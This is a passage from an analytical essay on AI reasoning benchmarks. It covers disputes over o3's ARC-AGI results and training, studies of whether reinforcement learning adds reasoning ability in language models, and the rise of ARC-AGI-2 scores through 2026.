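ARC's rules permit this kind of training. Chollet and colleagues describe the training tasks as a way to demonstrate the format and let a system learn the core-knowledge priors. Other entrants in 2024 trained on far more tasks. Researchers had released 400,000 ARC-like puzzles and a program that generates endless new versions of the 400 training tasks. MindsAI even trained its model on the public evaluation tasks. o3's 300 training tasks were modest by comparison, and far fewer than the tens of millions that Chollet had ruled out in his interview with Patel.

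Chollet and colleagues reported that no language-model entry that predicted the output grid directly had scored above 11 percent without further training on each test puzzle. Practice on 300 tasks alone would therefore probably not have taken an ordinary language model to 75.7 percent.

Still, practice seems to help more than the test's designers intended. Each task follows a different logic so that, in principle, nobody can prepare for it, but many tasks reward the same habits, such as treating touching cells of one colour as an object or looking for a symmetry. A solver that has learned to try these first has an advantage, like a person who has studied for a non-verbal IQ test. Chollet and his co-authors later conceded in *ARC-AGI-2* that some of the original tasks overlapped with patterns found elsewhere.

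This training weakens the comparison with people, who usually attempt the puzzles without practice. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an average human score of 64 percent on the public evaluation tasks. o3-preview scored 82.8 percent on them at low compute, but only after training on 300 puzzles with known answers. How well the average person would do after the same practice is unknown.

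A post on the forum LessWrong, *arc agi is a genuine agi test but o3 cheated*, extended the objection to comparisons between models. Its author soon withdrew the accusation of cheating but kept the argument that people use ARC as two different tests. Specialised competition systems fit themselves to the training tasks before trying the hidden ones, while general models like GPT-4o attempt the puzzles without that preparation. The specialised systems outscored o1 in 2024, and nobody concluded that they were smarter. On this view, o3-preview took the specialised systems' test, but people compared its score with those of general models.

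Several readers disagreed. One said the practice probably taught o3 the answer format and how to approach such puzzles. Another pointed out that people also learn from one puzzle to the next during a test. A third said nearly every advance in machine learning involves new data, so every result would need the same caveat. The author replied that a good test should explain its format in the prompt.

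These replies show that OpenAI did nothing improper, but some of the gap between o1's and o3-preview's scores may still come from training on ARC tasks. Both are general-purpose models, but OpenAI had disclosed deliberate training on ARC tasks only for o3-preview.

### The presentation and the missing run

Marcus accepted that OpenAI had followed the rules but thought the livestream should have been much clearer about the training. He wrote that the average listener may have thought o3 took the test after seeing only a few sample items, as a person would. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, knew that training on the training set was normal but was still disappointed. He had hoped that as models neared AGI, developers would "not need to really fine-tune/specifically train the model" for a particular task.

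Wolf's point is more important, because the test was supposed to measure how well a system handles tasks its developers did not prepare it for. Marcus's complaint is also fair, largely because of Sam Altman's garbled remark on the stream. Altman said something about targeting the benchmark, called it "awesome", and then said that OpenAI had not done specific work, though the next words are hard to make out. That is compatible with the employee's account, in which ARC tasks were a tiny part of a general training run. But a viewer could easily have wrongly concluded that o3 had not been trained on any ARC puzzles.

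Testing the same model without the ARC training would have settled most of this. The scientist Adan Becerra called for that test, Chollet publicly agreed, and Mitchell wondered in a footnote whether o3 would have done as well without the training. A score of 70 percent at low compute would have meant that the training hardly mattered, while 40 percent would have meant that it accounted for most of the improvement over o1.

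OpenAI never published a score for a version of o3 that hadn't trained on the 300 tasks. The LessWrong author suspected that this training accounted for most of o3's score, because otherwise OpenAI would surely have published the comparison. The missing comparison is weak evidence for that. OpenAI could easily have afforded the test, which would have cost about $2,000 for 100 puzzles with six attempts each at the price ARC Prize assumed in December. But if it had mixed the tasks into o3's general training, it may not have had a version without them, and making one could have meant repeating much of the training.

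### The April retest

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. ARC Prize ran both models at three levels of reasoning effort and published the results on 22 April. The effort levels control how long a model reasons, whereas December's low and high compute settings differed in the number of attempts, so "low" means different things in the two tests.

These are the scores on the semi-private tasks, with some earlier models for comparison:

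| System | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% |
| o3, medium effort | 53% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 42% |
| o3, low effort | 41% |
| o1, high effort | 35% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 34.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% |

At medium effort, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored 60 percent. It scored under 3 percent on the second version of the test.

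At high effort, both models failed to return answers to most tasks. o3 answered 37, 82 percent of them correctly, and o4-mini answered 29, 89 percent of them correctly. ARC Prize kept these scores off its leaderboard because the answered tasks were not a random sample. Answers that came back sooner were more often correct, and the unanswered tasks tended to be ones that models using less compute had also failed.

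o3 gave about 30 correct answers at high effort. Its score on the full set would therefore have been anywhere from 30 percent, if it had failed every missing task, to 93 percent, if it had solved them all. A range that wide is useless for comparison with December. ARC Prize also found that on tasks that both settings completed, high effort often used more tokens than medium to reach the same answer.

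ARC Prize listed five differences between the December and April models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture.

| | o3-preview | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version tested in December | A different, smaller model |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Test-time compute | Close to the maximum | Less, with December's level unavailable |
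| ARC training | 300 public training tasks | None directly, according to OpenAI |
| Product tuning | Not described | Tuned for chat and other products |

ARC Prize thought the released o3 had probably still been indirectly exposed to the public tasks, because the tasks and discussions of them are widespread online.

### Marcus's claim that the result did not replicate

To Marcus, the new scores seemed to confirm his suspicions. In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, he wrote that the "crown jewel" of the December demonstration had not held up. He quoted Knoop, who said that ARC Prize had spent more than $50,000 on the high-effort test and got results for fewer than half the tasks. Marcus said he was getting "Theranos vibes", referring to the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

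A failed replication requires someone to repeat the procedure and get a different result. ARC Prize tested a different model with less compute, so its lower score doesn't show that the December score was wrong. The Decoder's headline made the same mistake by treating the April test as a second measurement of the same system. Marcus could have said that the December result was impossible to replicate because OpenAI never sold o3-preview, which is a serious limitation for such a widely cited result. He had complained that nobody could try the model, and four months later he was right that customers did not get what the livestream had shown.

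Marcus's comparison with earlier systems was wrong in its details. He put o3's best stable score at 56 percent and said that, if the measures were the same, this was arguably worse than the 61 percent that Jacob Andreas's group at MIT had reached in November. The measures were different, because the MIT system's scores in the 60s came from the easier public tasks. On the semi-private tasks it scored 47.5 percent, while ARC Prize's published score for o3 was 53 percent. But Marcus could have made much the same point with other systems. Jeremy Berman's entry scored 53.6 percent on the semi-private tasks, and *ARC-AGI-2* lists the 2024 competition winner at 56 percent. So the o3 that customers could buy did no better on these puzzles than the best specialised systems of the year before, though unlike them it was a general-purpose model.

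Marcus also pointed to FrontierMath, another result from the December stream. He wrote that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath data that its competitors lacked, and had not acknowledged this. OpenAI also reported 32 percent on FrontierMath for o3-mini with a programming tool, while Epoch AI measured 11 percent. These are good reasons to distrust a company's own benchmark results. They are weaker reasons to doubt the December ARC scores, because ARC Prize verified those.

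Removing the ARC practice was one of several changes that could explain the fall from 75.7 to 53 percent, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Compute alone could account for much of the drop. Going from low to medium effort raised the released o3's score by 12 points with no change to the model. o3-preview also took a vote among at least six answers, whereas ARC Prize, according to Beger and colleagues, usually runs a model twice and counts a puzzle as solved if either answer is right. The released o3 was also a smaller model tuned for chat, which may have lowered its score further.

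One forum commenter found it suspicious that the ARC tasks were no longer in the training data. The commenter reasoned that OpenAI could not easily have removed the tasks' influence if they were just a small part of o3's general training, and thought it more likely that the company had tailored o3-preview to the test. The Decoder's report suggests a simpler explanation. If the released o3 was a smaller model with a different architecture, OpenAI would have trained it separately and could have left the tasks out.

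The retest is more useful as evidence of what a reasoning model could do without direct ARC training, though this relies on OpenAI's account of the training data, which outsiders could not check. ARC Prize wrote that typical systems that answer with a single chain of thought had levelled off at around 30 percent, and that o3 had roughly doubled that. This somewhat overstates the gain, since o1 had reached 35 percent at high effort, but o3's 18-point improvement over o1 is still large. ARC Prize thought that scaling up earlier base models could not easily explain the gain, and speculated that o3 might use an advanced sampling technique, though it acknowledged that it had no information about how the model was built.

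## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

The released o3's lead over o1 suggests that further reinforcement learning improved the model. Such training may teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only make the model more likely to give right answers that it already gave occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. Kambhampati's description of R1's training as guessing is a version of the sharpening view. R1's release allowed researchers to test the question by applying a published method to open models and comparing each one before and after training.

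### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score on a test is the average over its problems. Unlike a majority vote, pass@k needs only one right answer among the k. It therefore measures what a model can solve in k attempts, which is more than users get if they can't tell which answer is right.

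Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 20 percent of its attempts and the second in 5 percent. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90 percent and lowers its rate on the second to 0.1 percent.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 39% | 50% |
| 16 | 77% | 51% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 61% |

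The two curves cross between six and seven attempts. The trained model does much better on a single attempt, but the original solves more of the test problems when given many.

### The crossing curves

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models usually caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The paper tested mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

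A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

With that many attempts, a model might guess the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes. The base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems it solved. Luck therefore explains little of the result on those problems, though the researchers checked only a few AIME problems.

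They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The claim in the paper's summary that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark is a little too strong. Models trained with three of the six algorithms tested finished a fraction of a point ahead of the base model on this test at 256 attempts, and all six did so on MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems. The trained model fell clearly behind later in training, when it had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times.

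By contrast, a Qwen model trained on answers from R1, a stronger model, solved many more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. Yue and colleagues think reinforcement learning finds little new because the model learns only from its own answers, which rarely differ much from what it already tends to write.

This result is a problem for both sides of the scaling debate. It weakens the hope that reinforcement learning will let language models improve without limit, as it did for programs that play Go. But critics who accept that it only sharpens reasoning already in the base model have to concede that the reasoning came from pre-training. Predicting text had taught a fairly small model to solve most of the problems on an AIME exam, though unreliably.

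### Prolonged training

The main counterexample in 2025 was ProRL, a method for continuing reinforcement learning much longer than usual. NVIDIA researchers reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way learned to solve problems that the original model never solved, no matter how many attempts it made.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by some of ProRL's developers, checked the released models problem by problem, with thousands of attempts at most problems. The second version solved 48 problems that the starting model had not, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of those changes must be luck, since a problem that a model solves once in 5,000 attempts can easily be solved in one sample and not in another, but luck alone would not make losses outnumber gains by more than three to one.

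The gains in reliability were much larger. On a hard version of graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours, ProRL's first version raised the one-attempt score from 12 to 96 percent. The original and trained models both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, including a one-dimensional relative of ARC, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting puzzle, the trained model scored 28 percent with one attempt, compared with 4 percent for the original, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 percent and the original scored 40.

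So ProRL seems to have added some ability, but removed more. It started from an unusual base model, one that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1, which may have left less to discover. Wu and colleagues also examined OLMo-2, an open model with a billion parameters, and found that newly solved problems made up 10 percent of the trained model's successes, compared with 2 percent for ProRL. Even so, the trained OLMo-2 solved 83 new problems but failed 104 that it had solved before training.

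### Why training loses problems

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers the best explanation of these losses, and with it the strongest argument of 2026 that the training can add ability. A typical training run samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already practically 100 percent. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still push the model towards the methods it already uses most and away from rarer ones that would have solved other problems.

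Their measurements fit this account. Going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised the average one-attempt score on two difficult tests from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the average 256-attempt score fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

The researchers then trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, which DeepSeek's formula ignores. They gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes that answer less likely and others more likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. A refined version of the method solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 or 15 for two standard methods.

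They also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total score fell despite the gains. This is good evidence that a model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. It is weaker evidence that training created abilities the base model completely lacked, because a model with a true success rate of about 1 percent could also fail 256 times in a row. The experiments were also limited to one set of training problems and models of about 7 billion parameters.

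Reinforcement learning seems to work better when the model first sees a teacher's solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of training. In each round they picked 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed the model a teacher's solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The main obstacle may therefore be getting a first correct solution to reward.

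### Rewards for wrong answers

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) raised doubts about how much of the improvement had to do with correctness. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500, with the usual method but a different reward.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
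| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with even odds | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

The difference seems to come from a behavior that Qwen2.5-Math learned in pre-training. In 65 percent of its answers, it reasoned by writing Python code, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right much more often than the rest. Training with nearly every kind of reward raised the share to about 90 percent or more. Making the model begin its answer with a sentence about solving the problem in Python raised its score by 15 points with no further training. For models that wrote code badly or not at all, the same sentence usually lowered the score.

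Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to the rule that limits the size of each update. Random rewards should cancel out, but the limit acts unevenly and favours text the model already tends to write. Without the limit, scores rose or fell by chance.

Other researchers suspect that Qwen models were trained on the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contaminated training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards cause Qwen models to recall memorised answers. Results on the 2025 AIME, held after the training data for all these models ended, support a milder conclusion, since correct rewards had a clear advantage there and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

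These experiments show that a large gain by one family of models on a familiar test is poor evidence of new reasoning. They don't show that correct rewards are unnecessary in general. The experiments also weaken the case for sharpening, because Yue and colleagues relied mostly on Qwen2.5 models. If those base models had seen some of the test problems, a few of their rare successes may have come from memory.

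### Changes inside the model

Two studies from late 2026 examined the internals of small models and support the view that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities a model already has. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated a Qwen model's internal activity into recognisable components and tracked them through training. The components that grew most concerned layout, such as arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the marks around an answer. Artificially strengthening these components in the model as it was before reinforcement learning reproduced most of the gain, largely because the model then presented its answers in the form the grader required.

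In another Qwen model, training turned 29 school-level problems from wrong to right, but the untrained model could solve every one within 64 attempts. This is strong evidence of sharpening on easy problems, where one would most expect it. Longer training had a larger effect on the first model, whose accuracy rose from 30 to 41 percent after 2,000 further steps, even when the grader ignored layout.

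Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic mistakes in a small OLMo model's reasoning and measured how clearly the mistakes showed up in its internal activity. This hardly changed over 13 stages of training. They take this as evidence that training sharpened the model's existing abilities rather than adding new ones, but a model can improve at arithmetic without getting better at registering mistakes. The model also solved slightly more problems within 256 attempts, rising from 121 to 124 of 128.

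*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite result: 13 components linked to reasoning were near zero early in training and grew steadily. A component can be new without giving the model a new ability, so the behavioural tests matter more.

### Reasoning traces that mean nothing

Kambhampati's group asked whether a chain of thought has to make sense to help. *Beyond Semantics* (Kambhampati, 2025) describes models that the group trained from scratch on problems, solutions and a conventional solver's intermediate steps. The steps followed formal rules, so a program could check each one. The models did much better with the steps than without them, but they often reached a correct solution through invalid steps.

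The researchers then trained other models on steps unrelated to the problem. These models did about as well as the earlier ones, and better on problems unlike those in their training. The intermediate text evidently helped in some way other than by stating a valid argument.

In a position paper, *Position* (2025), the group argued that treating the raw text a model writes before its answer as thinking is wishful, gives users false confidence and may lead researchers astray. The claim does not cover the explanations a model writes afterwards or the results it gets from outside tools.

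The experiment is a good reason not to treat a fluent chain of thought as a record of how a model found its answer. It is weaker evidence on whether R1 or o3 can reason, because the group's models learned by imitating a solver on narrow formal problems, whereas R1-Zero developed its own text through training that rewarded right answers.

### The price of each gain

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from more test-time compute. He found that matching the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute typically takes 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Companies could afford early increases of that size because they had started from so little. Ord expected such increases to become impractical soon, after which most further gains would have to come from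 longer and more expensive answers.

Ord also made a rough comparison with pre-training. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Other researchers' estimates suggest that test-time compute would have to rise about 1,000-fold to match the effect of one such step, so by his ratio reinforcement learning compute would have to rise about a millionfold.

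One reason is that the reward carries little information. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimated that this reduces what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

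Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, and that data on scaling reinforcement learning are limited. Both points are fair, since Ord's ratio comes from one company's models and better methods could change it. His analysis is still a serious objection to expecting steady progress from more of the same training alone, whether that training sharpens existing abilities or adds new ones.

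### What the mathematics results imply

All the tests in these studies used problems with known answers. In 2026, however, AI systems settled open mathematical problems. Nobody had written the proofs before, so the systems could not have retrieved them whole from their training data. This rules out the crudest form of the sharpening claim, that training only makes a model quicker to retrieve stored solutions.

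A more careful form of the claim that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning ability is still tenable, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain how in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24 percent, and will probably fail in all of 128 attempts. If training raises each step to 70 percent, the model solves the whole problem 17 percent of the time. It can now solve a problem that had looked impossible because it has become more reliable at steps it could already do.

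The researchers tested this with four invented systems of algebra, so that the problems would be new to the models. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain followed the product of the success rates on its individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

The effect is much larger for long arguments. A model that gets each of 200 steps right 95 percent of the time completes the whole argument correctly about once in 28,500 attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. The same arithmetic may partly explain why, in a June 2025 study by Apple researchers, reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The calculation is only a rough guide, because a real proof also needs ideas and models can notice and repair mistakes.

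On this account, training can sharpen the steps and still produce a new ability to solve the problem, so part of the dispute is about words. The sharpening claim can also become impossible to refute. Wu and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so one can always say that the base model could have written the proof. The claim can be tested only if it sets a limit on the number of attempts. A fair test would take a system that found a proof and give its base version, say, a million attempts at the same problem, with a program to check them. Outsiders can't run this test on the leading companies' models because the base versions are not public.

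The mathematics results also do not show that reinforcement learning was responsible for them. Larger base models, longer reasoning and external proof checkers may all have contributed, and most of the studies that found sharpening used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and comparatively short training. But if reinforcement learning only amplifies what pre-training supplied, then pre-training had supplied enough to settle problems that mathematicians had not, and critics of scaling can no longer cite sharpening as a reason to expect a low limit on what models can do.

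## ARC-AGI-2, from 3 percent in 2025 to near saturation in 2026

Outsiders can't run training experiments on the leading companies' models, so they judge them mainly by test scores. By early 2025 the first ARC test could measure little further progress. ARC Prize released a second version in March 2025, three months after o3-preview's result. Like the first, it used coloured grids, gave a handful of demonstrations and allowed two guesses. Every model of the time failed it, but 20 months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent.

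### What ARC Prize changed

The original private tasks were open to brute-force search and also at risk of leaking. The organisers had used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions, and *ARC-AGI-2* estimates that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals a little about the hidden tasks, so teams could tune their systems to those tasks without seeing them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, adds that most of the original tasks take only one or two steps of reasoning.

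The new tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and more concepts per puzzle. ARC Prize also tried to make solvers combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways:

| Difficulty | Example from the test |
|---|---|
| Several rules at once | Crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape |
| Steps that build on each other | Place objects one at a time, with each position depending on the last |
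| Rules that depend on context | Stack the shapes at one side of the grid, with a colour cue deciding which side |
| Symbols defined in the puzzle | Use rectangles with holes as a key to the colours of other shapes with the same number of holes |

In ARC Prize's experience, leading AI systems had particular trouble with symbols. Here is a much smaller puzzle of that type, which uses the number of cells instead of the number of holes. R, B and G stand for red, blue and green, x stands for grey, and the dashes mark a dividing line.

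```
Demonstration 1
R . B B .        R . B B .
- - - - -   ->   - - - - -
x x . x .        B B . R .
```

Demonstration 2
R R . G .        R R . G .
- - - - -   ->   - - - - -
. x x . x        . R R . G

Test input
G . B B .
- - - - -
x . x . x
x . . . x
```

The shapes above the line are a key. In the first demonstration, a single cell stands for red and a pair for blue, and the grey shapes below take those colours. In the second, a single cell stands for green and a pair for red. In the test, the grey cell in the middle should turn green and the two upright pairs blue. The solver has to recognise that the top row is a key to be left unchanged, and read it afresh in every grid. A solver that learned "single cells turn red" from the first demonstration would fail on the second.

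### How people did

ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public in person. They made 13,405 attempts at test grids and got 62 percent right, usually in a little over two minutes. Their results were not clearly related to their jobs or their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles. Solving a task took an average of 2.7 minutes in this study. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a figure of about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for a task from the first version.

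The often-cited human score of 100 percent on ARC-AGI-2 is a group's combined result, with two to ten people trying each task. It is 100 percent by construction, because ARC Prize dropped any task that fewer than two people had solved. On the remaining tasks, individuals solved 66 percent of the test grids they attempted, and the average person's score is usually given as 60 percent. Both figures may slightly understate human ability, since ARC Prize counted any look longer than five seconds as an attempt and the testers had not practised.

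### The first scores and what sceptics made of them

ARC Prize published these results in May 2025, all on semi-private tasks:

| System | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| 2024 competition winner | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| 2020 competition winner | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |

In April ARC Prize had reported a slightly lower score for o3, 2.9 percent. Either way, o3 solved three or four of the 120 tasks. ARC Prize treats scores below 5 percent as noise, so the table can't show whether o3 was better than the brute-force program from 2020. Chollet had guessed in December 2024 that o3 might score under 30 percent, and the version OpenAI released scored far below that.

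These scores were a fair reason to doubt that o3 had anything like human reasoning ability. In a forum post that spring, one writer went further, saying ARC-AGI-2 could serve as a clear reminder that leading models were not close to AGI. The writer saw no reason to expect fast enough progress to reach AGI within five years, predicted that models would probably be only "somewhat better" in two years, and recommended watching the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best available measure of progress.

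By that measure the forecast was badly wrong. The best verified score passed 50 percent after about seven months and 95 percent after about 18. The post also said that solving the test would not make a model AGI, so the later scores don't refute its main claim. But they show that a near-zero score on a new test is weak evidence that progress will be slow.

### The scores and costs from 2025 to 2026

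ARC Prize (2025) published a review of the year on 5 December. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives more exact costs for two of the systems. IntuitionLabs, a company blog, lists the scores from early 2026. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from ARC Prize, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

| System | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 3.0% | |
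| NVARC, the 2025 competition winner | November 2025 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | 45% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | December 2025 | 54% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 83.3% | |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, later version | Early 2026 | 84.6% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | |

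NVARC's score is from the private tasks. ARC Prize matched the private and semi-private sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point, which makes scores on the two sets easier to compare than on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $150 per session plus $5 for each task they solved, which came to roughly $11 to $14 per solved test grid. In late 2025 the cheaper models cost much less than that but were much less accurate than people, while the most accurate systems cost more. Prices then fell on ARC-AGI-2 too. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that ARC Prize measured Qwen3.8-27B, a model anyone can download, at 42.4 percent for $0.45 per task. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 at about a fifth of the cost.

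### Refinement loops

The best system in ARC Prize's 2025 review came from Poetiq, a small company that used Google's model rather than training its own for the purpose. Poetiq wrapped the model in a refinement loop, in which the system proposes a solution, tests it, and uses the result to propose a better one.

In the key puzzle above, a model might first write a program that turns single cells red and pairs blue. The program reproduces the first demonstration but gets both colours wrong in the second. The loop returns this failure to the model, which might then try giving each grey shape the colour of the shape in the key that has the same width. This program reproduces both demonstrations, so the loop stops. But the right program counts cells, and this one would colour the upright pairs in the test green because they are only one cell wide. Passing the demonstrations is a useful check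 on a rule, but it doesn't prove the rule is right.

Greenblatt's 2024 method was an early version of this with a single round of repairs, and the loops of 2025 repeated the cycle. Jeremy Berman had a model write rules in plain English instead of Python and revise the most promising ones. Eric Pang's system wrote Python and kept a library of useful pieces that it could reuse on later puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) gives their ARC-AGI-2 scores as 29.4 and 26.0 percent, at a time when models alone scored much lower.

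Chollet and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include test-time training. They also say a chain of thought can work the same way when a model checks and corrects itself. This stretches the idea much as Chollet had stretched "program synthesis".

Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent but multiplied the cost per task by 38. Some of that gain may come just from spending more. But Google's Deep Think, which also spends more on each task, cost over twice as much as Poetiq's system and scored nine points lower. So checking candidate rules against the demonstrations seems to have been a better use of the money than longer reasoning alone.

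That supported Chollet's view that a language model needs something else to search and verify, but the advantage did not last long. Later in December, Poetiq's loop with GPT-5.2 scored 75 percent on the public tasks for under $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). By March, new models from OpenAI and Google had scored higher than that on the semi-private tasks without Poetiq's loop. Chollet and colleagues had expected companies to build such improvements into their own systems. They may have done so, but OpenAI and Google don't publish enough about their models to confirm it.

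### Signs of ARC data in training

ARC Prize sends each grid to a model as a table of digits, with a prompt that doesn't include the name ARC or the colours the digits stand for. Yet when ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." These are the colours ARC uses to display 3 and 6. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

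The model's training data almost certainly contained some ARC material. But the public tasks and the colour code have been on the internet since 2019, so a model could learn the code from ordinary web pages. The quotation does not show that Google trained the model to solve ARC puzzles, let alone that the model had seen the hidden ones. Chollet and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the exposure was accidental or intentional, or how much it had raised scores.

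Their explanation is that a model can overfit to a test without memorising any of its questions. If the hidden tasks are similar enough to the public ones, a model that has learned tricks for solving the public tasks will do well on both. The Decoder wrote more bluntly that a test of human-like abstraction was becoming an optimization target.

In *ARC-AGI-2*, the same researchers had written that it should not be possible to prepare for any task in advance and that, to the best of their knowledge, every task was entirely novel. Less than a year later, they thought that models were benefiting from preparation. But they also wrote that reasoning models had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve new problems, and could adapt to tasks "somewhat removed" from what they knew.

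From this they concluded more broadly that AI can now reliably automate a kind of task if the training data covers the subject well and something can check the answers. They wrote that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way. Their view improves on the old claim that models only retrieve what they have memorised, because it allows for real reasoning within a familiar subject. But it is almost as hard to refute, because nobody has a measure of how well training data covers a subject.

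Nguyen and Trinh's competition experiments partly test how much practice matters. They started with NVARC's puzzle-solving model, already trained on 3.26 million examples made from ARC-like puzzles. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised its average score on the semi-private set from 29.0 to 31.7 percent. They also generated 95,993 new puzzles from 12,000 rules, but no model trained on these did better than the one trained on the real tasks.

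On the same hardware, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general-purpose reasoning model, scored 56.7 percent with a tool for checking its programs. If practice on puzzles mattered most, the specialised model should have done better. The comparison is imperfect because Alibaba, Qwen's developer, may also have trained it on ARC-like puzzles. Even so, such practice is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

### Very small networks

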